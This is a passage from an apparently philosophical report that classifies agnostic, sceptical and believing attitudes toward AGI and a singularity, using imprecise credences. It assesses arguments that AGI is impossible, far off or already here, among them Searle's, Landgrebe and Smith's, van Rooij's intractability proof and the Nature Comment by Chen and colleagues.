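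An agnostic doesn't have to be perfectly neutral. In a footnote, Friedman allows that a person who suspends judgement may favour one answer, provided she hasn't decided which is true. Friedman calls this "committed indecision". So someone can find the case for AGI somewhat better than the case against it and still be agnostic.

### Not knowing and being unable to know

Someone who says we don't know whether AGI is coming may mean that nobody has found out yet, or that nobody can find out. Philosophers of religion call these positions soft and hard agnosticism. On whether an AI could have conscious experiences, Tom McClelland's *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) defends a position between the two, which he calls "hard-ish" agnosticism.

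McClelland imagines an AI that works on the same principles as present systems but has every feature that scientists have proposed as a sign of consciousness. One such feature comes from global workspace theory, according to which a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many different processes at once. Experiments on people support the theory, and McClelland thinks we can cautiously extend it to other animals. But the experiments don't show whether this broadcasting is enough to produce consciousness anywhere or only as part of a living organism. To decide that, we would have to know why some processes come with experience at all, and nobody does. Features that would be strong evidence of consciousness in an octopus are therefore no evidence in the machine. McClelland thinks we have no evidence either way, rather than evenly balanced evidence.

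McClelland's hard-ish agnostic accepts that the obstacles are serious, that nobody knows how to overcome them, and that they may or may not be permanent. A hard agnostic goes further and claims that nobody could ever know. Many scientific problems looked insoluble in principle until someone solved them, so a hard agnostic would have to know that this one is different, which is a bold claim for someone who professes ignorance. McClelland isn't optimistic, though. In 1886 Huxley compared the way nervous tissue produces consciousness to the appearance of the djinn when Aladdin rubbed his lamp, and McClelland thinks science has made no progress on that mystery since.

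Huxley seems to have held a similar view. He had "a pretty strong conviction" that the problem of existence was insoluble. But in *Agnosticism and Christianity*, another essay from 1889, he was reluctant to call anything "unknowable". He was sure that some things were beyond his own faculties, but he didn't know whether anyone else could know them.

The same distinctions apply to AGI, except that people can test for AGI, because it is a matter of what a system can do and learn. With consciousness, if McClelland is right, we might build a conscious machine and never find out that it was conscious. Once people agree on a definition of AGI and a set of tests, they should be able to find out in 2040 whether it exists, so hard agnosticism about that date can only be about what we can know beforehand.

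A soft agnostic might expect a few more years of measurements to make the answer fairly clear. A hard agnostic might argue that AGI depends on discoveries that nobody can foresee without already having made them. Someone who follows McClelland's model would say that nobody has a reliable way to forecast such discoveries and that there is little sign of one, but would not rule one out. The claim that AGI is possible is different, because building an AGI would prove it but no number of years without one would disprove it.

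People also disagree about who ought to suspend judgement. *On the suspension of belief and disbelief* (2011) describes a distinction by the philosopher Graham Oppy, whose "strong" agnostic holds that reasonable people are obliged to suspend judgement. McClelland is also a strong agnostic, since he thinks agnosticism is the only justifiable stance on artificial consciousness. A more modest agnostic might be an economist who has never followed AI research and suspends judgement about AGI, but accepts that someone better informed could reasonably have a definite view.

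Finally, McClelland distinguishes agnosticism from uncertainty, because someone who is uncertain can still reach a tentative verdict. He quotes four writers on artificial consciousness who all stress their uncertainty. Anil Seth and Peter Godfrey-Smith cautiously deny that his imagined machine would be conscious, while Susan Schneider and Jonathan Birch cautiously say that it would be. By the same reasoning, a person who says that AGI almost certainly won't arrive by 2040, but that she might be wrong, is a cautious sceptic rather than an agnostic.

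### Why agnosticism is not a credence of 0.5

An agnostic might have a credence of 0.5, but so might someone with excellent evidence for that number. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair has such evidence when she gives heads a credence of 0.5. If the coin is bent and she doesn't know which side it favours or how strongly, she might still choose 0.5, because she has no more reason to expect heads than tails.

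Suppose each coin then lands heads ten times in a row. Her credence that the fair coin will land heads next time stays at 0.5, because she knows the run was luck. If she began by treating every possible bias of the bent coin as equally likely, her new credence for that coin should be (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is 11/12, or about 0.92. Both credences started at 0.5, but she knew more about the fair coin.

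But treating every bias as equally likely is itself an assumption, and she had no evidence for it. She might instead have started out thinking that most bent coins are nearly fair. If she had been as confident of this as someone who began with the equal-bias assumption and then saw nine heads and nine tails, the same run of ten heads would have raised her credence only to 20/30, about 0.67.

An imprecise credence, which is a range of credences rather than a single number, lets her avoid choosing between such assumptions. If all she knows is that the bent coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, her credence in heads can be that range. One common way to interpret the range is by the bets she would accept. She would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and she would sell such a ticket for 80 cents or more. At prices in between, she would do neither. With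 the fair coin, she would buy at 49 cents or sell at 51.

The idea that agnosticism is a credence of 0.5 also fails when there are more than two possible answers. AGI might arrive before 2040, between 2040 and 2100, or not by 2100. A person could be agnostic about all three. But exactly one must happen, so her credences have to add up to 1, and three credences of 0.5 add up to 1.5.

Some philosophers think that suspending judgement means having a precise credence, but not necessarily 0.5. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) defends, against an argument of Friedman's, the view that belief is a credence of 1, disbelief is a credence of 0, and suspension is any precise credence in between. Even if this is a good theory of belief, it isn't much use in arguments about AGI. Hardly anyone has a credence of exactly 0 or 1 that AGI will arrive by 2040, so nearly everyone would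 be agnostic, including a person who thinks there is one chance in fifty.

That person, whose credence in AGI by 2040 is 0.02, is better described as a sceptic. She would be very surprised if AGI arrived by then. An agnostic might instead have a credence that is the range from 0.05 to 0.6. The agnostic thinks the evidence is compatible with considering AGI by 2040 very unlikely, and also with considering it more likely than not. She doesn't have to treat every opinion as equally good. She disagrees with the sceptic, because 0.02 is below her whole range, and with an enthusiast at 0.9, which is above it.

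The middle of the agnostic's range, 0.325, shouldn't be read as her actual credence. A forecaster might have a credence of exactly 0.325 because she has built a detailed model and trusts it. By Friedman's account, the forecaster may also be suspending judgement about whether AGI will arrive, since she hasn't decided on yes or no. But unlike the agnostic, she has decided how probable it is. Most arguments about AGI are about that probability, so it makes sense to reserve "agnostic" for someone who hasn't settled it.

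McClelland's standard is stricter. He says the evidence about artificial consciousness warrants "*no* level of confidence either way", which sounds more like a range from 0 to 1 than one from 0.05 to 0.6. That may be appropriate if there is no evidence at all. But there is some evidence about AGI, such as the growing range of tasks that AI systems can do, so an agnostic about AGI can reasonably rule out some probabilities, though how wide a range the evidence justifies is a separate question.

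Having a range of credences doesn't make someone an agnostic, however. If a person's credence is anywhere from 0.001 to 0.04, every number in her range makes the claim very improbable, so she is a sceptic with an imprecise credence. An agnostic's range includes numbers that would support quite different verdicts. Some people will be hard to classify, because there is no exact point at which "improbable" becomes "very improbable", but this doesn't affect the clear cases.

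### Agnostic about AGI, sceptical about a singularity

Under these ranges, someone can be agnostic about whether AGI will arrive but sceptical that it would lead to a singularity. For example, her credence that AGI will arrive by 2100 might range from 0.1 to 0.8, while her credence that a singularity will follow by 2100 if AGI does arrive ranges only from 0.01 to 0.05, perhaps because she expects shortages of energy, equipment and experimental data to slow progress.

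If a singularity requires AGI, her credence that there will be a singularity by 2100 is the product of the two. The lowest value is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the highest is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The highest is forty times the lowest, so she is very unsure of the exact number, but even the highest is only one chance in twenty-five. She is therefore consistent in being agnostic about AGI and sceptical about a singularity.

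The calculation assumes that she allows every combination of the two factors. She might think, for example, that AGI is likely only if it needs enormous amounts of hardware, which would make an explosion less likely. Her range would then be narrower, but still between 0.001 and 0.04.

Her scepticism comes almost entirely from her low credence that a singularity would follow AGI. If she learned that someone had built AGI, her credence in AGI would rise from between 0.1 and 0.8 to 1, but her credence in a singularity would rise only to between 0.01 and 0.05. To change her mind about the singularity, a critic would have to argue about what happens after AGI, not about how close AGI is. If her conditional credence ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, the product would range from 0.001 to 0.72, and she would be agnostic about both AGI and the singularity.

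Someone who is sceptical about AGI can't consistently be agnostic about a singularity if a singularity requires AGI. Suppose she has a credence of 0.02 that AGI will arrive by 2100 but claims to be agnostic about a singularity by then, with a range from 0.05 to 0.6. The singularity can't be more probable than AGI, so her range can't include any number above 0.02.

Her position is flawed because it would lead her to accept two bets that together lose her money whatever happens. She should be glad to pay 4 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a singularity by 2100, because even her lowest credence makes it worth 5 cents. She should also be glad to sell, for 3 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2100, because she thinks it is worth only 2 cents. The two deals leave her 1 cent poorer. If there is a singularity, AGI has arrived too, so she wins $1 and pays out $1. If neither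 happens, no more money changes hands. If AGI arrives without a singularity, she pays out $1 and wins nothing.

She may have meant that she is sceptical about AGI but agnostic about whether a singularity would follow if it came, which is a coherent position. With a credence of 0.02 in AGI and of 0.05 to 0.6 in a singularity given AGI, her overall credence in a singularity would be between 0.001 and 0.012. Or she may be using "singularity" in a sense that doesn't require AGI, such as Vinge's, in which case a low credence in AGI doesn't limit her credence in a singularity.

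### Where people actually stand

The labels people choose for themselves don't reliably indicate which of these attitudes they hold. Luciano Floridi's *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015) describes two rival "Churches". Singularitarians believe that artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it might well dominate humanity, and that the present generation must either prevent it or make sure it is benign. AItheists believe that computers only manipulate symbols, so they can't think or know anything and there is nothing to discuss. Floridi thinks both are mistaken. A later version of the essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, adds that good philosophy is nearly always "in the boring middle".

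Floridi is a sceptic, though he rejects an argument that AI is impossible. He writes that true AI, by which he means machines like HAL 9000 or C-3PO, is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". He compares two uses of "could". Someone who already feels unwell could be sick tomorrow, and he could also be a butterfly that dreams of being human. Neither involves a contradiction, but only the illness is worth worrying about, and Floridi thinks superintelligence is like the butterfly case. He also offered what he called a safe bet, that he would eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a well-known version of the Turing test before July 2018.

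Floridi calls true AI "utterly implausible" mainly because we have no idea how to begin engineering it, which he puts down partly to how little we understand our own brains. An agnostic could accept this and conclude only that building such a machine might be extremely hard, or might be easier than it looks. Floridi's stronger conclusion needs a further assumption, perhaps that people rarely build things they don't understand. He and the agnostic disagree about whether that assumption holds.

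Floridi, too, is sceptical about machines that think. But he accepts that machines will do more and more tasks better than we do, so he is a believer in automation. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* he describes AI as successful agency without intelligence, and says it would be wrong to deny that this is a revolution. If AGI requires only the full range of human abilities, and not understanding, his position on it is less clear, though he calls worries about superintelligence "laughable".

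Fisher and Severini call a transformationalist or a sceptic "strong" or "weak" partly according to how much that person thinks anyone can know. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, counts as a weak transformationalist because he doesn't think a radical change is guaranteed. The strong sceptics are a mixed group that includes more than just the people surest that no such change will come.

Their main example of a weak sceptic is Theodore Modis, who has spent decades fitting curves to technological trends. He accepts that long-range forecasts are possible but argues that Kurzweil chose the wrong curve, because growth under competition follows an S-curve and levels off. He therefore offers a rival forecast. His method also has problems. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to stabilise at around 72%, whereas Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United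 States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had already said that his figure was only notional.

The strong sceptics include the philosopher John Searle, who argued that intelligence is a product of biology, so no computer program could have it. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu are also strong sceptics, and their objections are partly about forecasting. According to Fisher and Severini, strong sceptics like Boden hold that nobody can make meaningful long-term predictions about technology, or at least that such predictions deserve less attention than nearer-term ones. Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years and doubted that anyone could forecast further ahead.

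Someone who denies only that long-range forecasts are possible is an agnostic about the long run. If she thinks no forecasting method could ever work, she is a hard agnostic. If she thinks only that nobody has a method that works, she is closer to McClelland's position. Calling her a strong sceptic suggests that she is more certain than Modis that there will be no singularity, but she may be less certain.

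| Person | Fisher and Severini's label | Attitude in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Strong transformationalist | Believer in a singularity |
| Bostrom | Weak transformationalist | Believer, but not certain |
| Modis | Weak sceptic | Sceptic about Kurzweil's singularity |
| Searle | Strong sceptic | Sceptic about the possibility of machine intelligence |
| Boden | Strong sceptic | Sceptic about the singularity, with doubts about all distant forecasts |
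| Acemoglu | Strong sceptic | Sceptic about large effects within ten years, agnostic about later ones |

Acemoglu's combination is coherent, since a person can have good evidence about the next ten years and hardly any about the next fifty. Boden's needs more care, because she calls herself a sceptic about both the singularity and long-term prediction. If nobody can say anything useful about technology in 2100, nobody can rule out a singularity by then. Her argument against forecasting supports her doubts about Kurzweil's confidence, but she needs other grounds for giving the singularity a low probability herself, such as the obstacles to AGI that she describes.

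People who refuse to give any number are harder to classify. In one online exchange, a writer complained that anyone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years shouldn't be called a sceptic, since nobody who gave even odds to an alien invasion would be called an "alien invasion risk skeptic". A commenter replied that the sceptics in question deliberately have no number, and had not weighed all the evidence and arrived at something below 1%. One of them had checked what enthusiasts said about his own field, materials science, and was so unimpressed that he no longer considered AGI from present methods in the near future a reasonable hypothesis. The commenter said that, to such people, the warnings sound more like being told that a heater might summon a fire demon than being advised to keep it away from the curtains.

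These people look like agnostics because they give no probability, but they treat the claim as Huxley treated claims about demons. He was a sceptic about demons, and he gave no probability either. If a critic asked which number they think would be better, they could answer with a range that is low throughout, such as "something under one in twenty", without being any more precise.

A better test is to ask such a person about the opposite claim. An agnostic who finds "AGI will arrive within thirty years" unsupported should be nearly as unwilling to accept "AGI will not arrive within thirty years". If he readily accepts the negative claim, he is a sceptic, whatever he says about numbers. If he would rather not discuss either claim because the subject bores him, Friedman wouldn't count him as an agnostic, since he is more like the man who went off to talk to the plumber. If he checked only the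 claims about materials science and has never thought about the rest, he may not yet have any attitude to AGI.

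## Arguments that AGI is impossible or far off

Sceptics doubt AGI for different reasons. Some argue that no computer could match human intelligence. Others think "general intelligence" is a myth, so there is nothing definite to build. Many AI researchers accept that AGI is possible but doubt that present methods will produce it. These views don't always support one another, because if the term "AGI" has no meaning, the claim that AGI is impossible has no meaning either.

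### Performance without understanding

John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, though he has no idea what the characters mean. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols only according to rules about their form. Searle concluded that running a program, however good, can't be enough to make a machine understand anything.

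The usual objection is that the man is only part of the system. No single brain cell understands Chinese either, so perhaps the room as a whole understands it even though the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's critics think the memorised rules might amount to a second mind that the man can't access. Philosophers still disagree about this more than forty years later.

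Whether Searle is right doesn't matter for AGI in the sense used here, which requires human abilities. His thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If his argument is sound, it shows that a machine could converse as well as a person without understanding anything. It leaves open whether a program could have all human abilities.

The claim that a machine without understanding must eventually fail at unfamiliar problems is a prediction about behaviour, and it needs its own evidence. It may be true, but it conflicts with Searle's story, in which the rulebook never fails. His argument supports only the narrower point that good performance doesn't prove understanding. That matters a great deal to whether a machine has a mind, but much less to whether it could do a person's job.

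### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who develops AI software, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that machines will fall short of human performance. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), their first premise is that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Their second is that a computer can do only what a mathematical model describes, whether a programmer writes the model or a neural network extracts it from data. Their third is that nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of such a complex system. They conclude that no computer will have human intelligence.

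They call a system complex if its parts and their interactions keep changing, and if its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings. A planet will follow the same equations next year as it does now, but a single remark in a conversation can change what both people are trying to achieve, and they may go on to discuss something that nobody has discussed before. Past conversations are therefore not a representative sample of future ones, and a network that has learned from them can't be relied on to continue a new one sensibly.

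The third premise is plausible if an adequate model has to predict what a particular person will do. But a machine can match a person's abilities without predicting her behaviour. Two friends can converse well without being able to predict each other's next sentence. Similarly, a weather simulation can produce realistic storms even though nobody can forecast next month's. Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that a computer can't duplicate a particular person, and AGI doesn't require such a duplicate.

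Language is also now an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith, whose book has a chapter on why machines will not master it. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that people in a Turing test judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes this as much more often than they judged actual humans to be human. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that chatting by text with a stranger is much easier than working with the same colleagues for years. Their argument still gives a good reason to be careful with systems trained on past data when circumstances change, though people who rely on past experience have the same difficulty.

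### The intractability proof

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't think AGI is impossible in principle. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that making a human-like or human-level mind by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the work needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could do it in practice. If a method takes n² steps for a problem of size n, then going from size 10 to size 100 raises the number of steps from 100 to 10,000. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the number rises from about a thousand to about 10³⁰.

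"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real company. Ingenia can draw error-free examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves roughly as people do.

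The standard for "roughly" is very low. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, and people might show two of them in a given situation. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour 25% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. In general, if B is the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ the human-like ones in situation s, the program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

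where n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The learning method doesn't even have to work every time. It only needs a probability of success that is above a similarly tiny minimum.

The proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve a puzzle that is known to be hard:

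1. The puzzle, called Perfect-vs-Chance, provides samples that each pair a string of 0s and 1s with a single 0 or 1, the answer. Either some short, efficient program predicts the answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard. A fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist.
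3. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Give it samples from the puzzle, with the strings as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours".
4. Test the program it produces on new samples. Repeat the whole procedure several times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise nothing short could have beaten chance. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the method would have found something better than chance.
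6. Ingenia's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since no fast method can solve it, Ingenia can't have a fast method.

Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it looks in casual tests. They also rule out building the mind in pieces. If engineers could quickly learn each human capacity separately and quickly combine the results, they would have a fast way to build the whole mind, which is impossible by their proof.

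*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that step 3 is the weak point. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the puzzle's samples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method that works on human behaviour may be useless on most of those patterns, yet the proof requires Ingenia's method to work on all of them. With that requirement, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

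Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with anything else. The same reasoning would prove that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although researchers trained a network to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is lighter or darker than a medium grey, a task that is certainly feasible.

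Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learning method can exploit. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow those of grammar. Convolutional networks learn quickly from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no learner could be expected to work out the pattern from examples.

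A defender of the proof might reply that people with enough time and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function, so human behaviour does contain patterns that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use paper, the data might include their written working, which could make learning much easier. Leaving out this working can make the problem unfair. No machine could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a random key it never sees, but its failure would reveal nothing interesting about intelligence.

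Ingenia's failure doesn't show that real engineers must fail. Van Rooij and colleagues say it does, because real engineers have worse data than the perfect data supplied to Ingenia. But they also made Ingenia's task much harder by requiring a method that can learn any pattern at all, which real engineers don't need.

The low standard is also a problem for the argument. A program that picks the next word of an English sentence at random from fifty thousand words will be right about once in fifty thousand tries, and language models do far better than that. Van Rooij and her co-authors could correctly answer that success at one level of complexity doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations become ever more complicated. But for the same reason, the theorem can't show whether the situations people actually face are too complicated.

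Finally, the formal task requires a machine to behave like a person, but AGI only has to be as capable as one. AlphaZero, for example, became better at chess than any human without learning from human games. So even a sound proof that machines can't copy human behaviour wouldn't show that AGI is impossible.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning can produce AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Their theorem refutes any claim to have a fast learning method that is guaranteed to work on all data. Whether human abilities are learnable remains an empirical question.

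### Is general intelligence a myth?

Some critics think the pursuit of AGI is misconceived. *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, a 2025 paper, takes this view, as its title suggests. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who works on AI and games, also holds it. He calls AGI a convenient fiction, according to *AGI's ETA*, a notice from his university, NYU Tandon. He is more worried about a society that hands over so much of its thinking to AI that people have little room left to excel.

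Some critics argue that the term "AGI" refers to no particular thing, and that predictions about it are therefore meaningless. Their usual reasons are that people define AGI in conflicting ways and that human intelligence is itself specialised.

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who claim that AGI already exists, give a good answer to the point about definitions. They admit that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but say that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). People clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. The word "adult" is vague in the same way. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult in the ordinary sense, but a forty-year-old is certainly one.

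This reply shows that the concept isn't meaningless, but not that we can apply it to present AI systems, which may be more like eighteen-year-olds than forty-year-olds. It also assumes that people are clear examples of general intelligence. In the comments on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran thinks the important step comes when Chen and his co-authors set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans. They call that view coherent, but too far removed from most discussion of AI. Turing had a precise notion of a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that another machine can, but Easwaran isn't convinced that Turing would have applied it to intelligence.

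The working definition avoids Easwaran's worry because it requires only the human range of abilities. The limits of that range are imprecise, but a system that could take over any office job after the training a new employee gets would clearly fall within it. We can sensibly ask whether such a system will exist by 2040 even if we never agree on borderline cases.

The critics are right that many claims about AGI are too vague to assess. A law that takes effect "when AGI arrives" needs a definition of AGI, and so does a company's promise of AGI to its investors. But this objection doesn't support scepticism about AGI arriving by any particular date, because a critic would first have to choose a definition and then give other evidence that AGI is improbable by that date.

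### Doubts about present methods

AI researchers more often say that AGI is a long way off, or at least that their field is taking the wrong approach. The usual evidence for this is a March 2025 report by a presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). The society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the work, which covers seventeen topics including AGI (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). In the panel's survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in yielding AGI.

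The survey had 475 participants. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% were from universities and 53% were from North America. Teun van der Weij, who summarised the survey online, adds that 19% came from companies. The people doing most of the scaling were therefore a small minority of the sample. They may know more about what scaling can achieve, though they also have more reason to be optimistic.

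Press reports changed the question slightly. The survey asked about current approaches in general, but The Decoder's headline is about language models. TechSpot describes the question as one about adding computing power and data to current models, which is a natural but narrow reading of "scaling up". If developers gave a language model a new kind of long-term memory and the result was AGI, one respondent might say that a current approach had succeeded, and another that it had needed something new. They could have given different answers to the survey even if both had predicted the event correctly.

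The Decoder reports that the panel's members thought current systems were poor at long-term planning and causal reasoning, couldn't learn continuously, and lacked the structured memory for past events that people have. The objection about planning is somewhat weaker now that newer systems complete much longer tasks. The objection about continuous learning is harder to answer with better test scores, because a system can look something up in its notes without having learned it.

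Someone can doubt that scaling current approaches will produce AGI and still expect AGI. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that scaling will produce AGI by 2060 and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance that some other approach will do so by then. Her credence in AGI by 2060 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so she thinks it more likely than not, even though she is among the 76% who call success by scaling unlikely. The survey figure would be evidence of scepticism about AGI only if the respondents also doubted that anyone would find another approach.

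TechSpot quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticising the vast sums that companies have spent on scaling without a comparable effort to understand what they were building. He has also warned for years that machines more intelligent than people could be extremely dangerous, which implies that he thinks they can be built.

Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of the AI companies who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He objects to the method most companies use, but his own research also aims at human-level AI. He has spent years on an alternative in which a system learns to predict how the world behaves from video and other sensory data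 instead of from text alone. He also dislikes the word "general", because he thinks human intelligence is specialised.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules to reason reliably. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. Someone could agree with him about Astra and still have no view about what a hybrid system might do in 2040.

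Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is the most optimistic of the three. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *AGI is still a decade away*, he said that AI agents lacked several things a human employee has, including the ability to keep learning from what people tell them. He expected researchers to need about ten years to fix this. People quote the remark as an admission that AGI is far off, and it does contradict forecasts of AGI next year. But most people outside the field would find a credible forecast of AGI by the mid-2030s extraordinary, and as this report uses the term, Karpathy is not a sceptic about AGI by 2040.

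Doubts about current methods can still support scepticism that AGI will arrive soon. If present methods can't produce AGI, researchers will have to find one that can, and nobody knows how long that will take. The argument is strongest against AGI arriving in the next few years and weakens over longer periods.

### The claim that AGI already exists

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy, argued in a Comment in *Nature* that AGI already exists. They began with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and concluded that current language models qualify by reasonable standards.

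According to Johnson, Chen and his co-authors sort their evidence into three tiers. A system reaches the lowest tier if it can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors say that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third, which few people reach. They add that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

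Much of the argument that language models have general intelligence consists of denying that general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design, a body or independent goals. Dropping each requirement makes it easier for a language model to qualify, so it matters whether dropping it is justified.

They are clearly right that intelligence doesn't require perfection, since intelligent people misremember things and hold false beliefs. They are also right that no individual can do every cognitive task. But a person who can't read a balance sheet can usually learn to, so she may be capable of a very wide range of tasks despite the gaps in what she can do now. This defence works for a machine only if it can fill its gaps too.

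This makes the Comment's treatment of learning its most doubtful part. Critics object that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. The Comment replies, in a passage that one critic quotes on Daily Nous, that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is just as good as one who took a year. But if the definition of general intelligence includes learning new tasks, the speed of learning is part of the ability. The two chess players are equal once both have finished learning, but an employer filling a newly created role would have to wait nine years longer for the slow learner.

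Their view of goals raises a similar problem. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could give accurate answers without ever starting a conversation. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and complains that the comparison gives little reason to doubt this. Some cognitive work does seem to require forming new goals. A hospital manager has to notice problems nobody has asked her about, and an oracle could do her job only if someone else knew which questions to ask.

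Daniel Story, also commenting there, finds an inconsistency in how Chen and his co-authors treat the body. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it an "anthropocentric bias" to require the cognitive tasks that involve controlling a body. They could have avoided the problem by limiting their definition to non-physical tasks, as the Google DeepMind grid does, but that would have narrowed their claim.

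Other critics deny that behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin revives an old counterexample, a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed input. It would converse perfectly but have no intelligence. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks it still proves that good answers and intelligence are different things. He adds that evidence about how a system works is also relevant. In a grocery store, a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations.

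In *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we already know how language models generate their answers and don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. He allows that AGI is possible in principle, but says that establishing it would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. This standard seems too strict. Every computer has some mechanism, and a complete account of it would explain everything the computer does. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would still be intelligent. Bergen also denies that we understand language models this well, since their makers still can't say in detail how their abilities emerged.

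Maudlin's objection is better, but like Searle's it is about whether something has real intelligence. If AGI is defined by ability, the question is more about what a machine can do than about how it came to be able to do it. A machine that could do every cognitive task people can do would have the same effect on employment whether or not it met Maudlin's standard for intelligence.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, points out that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", though the two can differ a good deal. It is reasonable to say that a model that writes programs, discusses history and solves unfamiliar puzzles has some general intelligence, since it is not a narrow system like Deep Blue. The claim that it matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, is much stronger, and olympiad medals and conversations don't establish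 it.

Chen and Marcus could therefore agree about every test result so far and still disagree about whether AGI exists. If they first agreed that "almost all cognitive tasks" includes learning an unfamiliar job and doing it for six months, their disagreement would be factual, and a company could test it by giving a system such a job and comparing it with a new hire.

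## Arguments for and against a singularity

AGI would lead to a singularity only if AI systems went on to produce better AI systems, quickly enough and for long enough to change human affairs radically. The argument that they would goes back to I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines.

If people designed such a machine, it should be able to design a better one, and each successor could do the same. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

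At most, this shows that each machine could design a better one, but an intelligence explosion also depends on how much better the next machine would be and how long it would take to build.

### Chalmers's three premises

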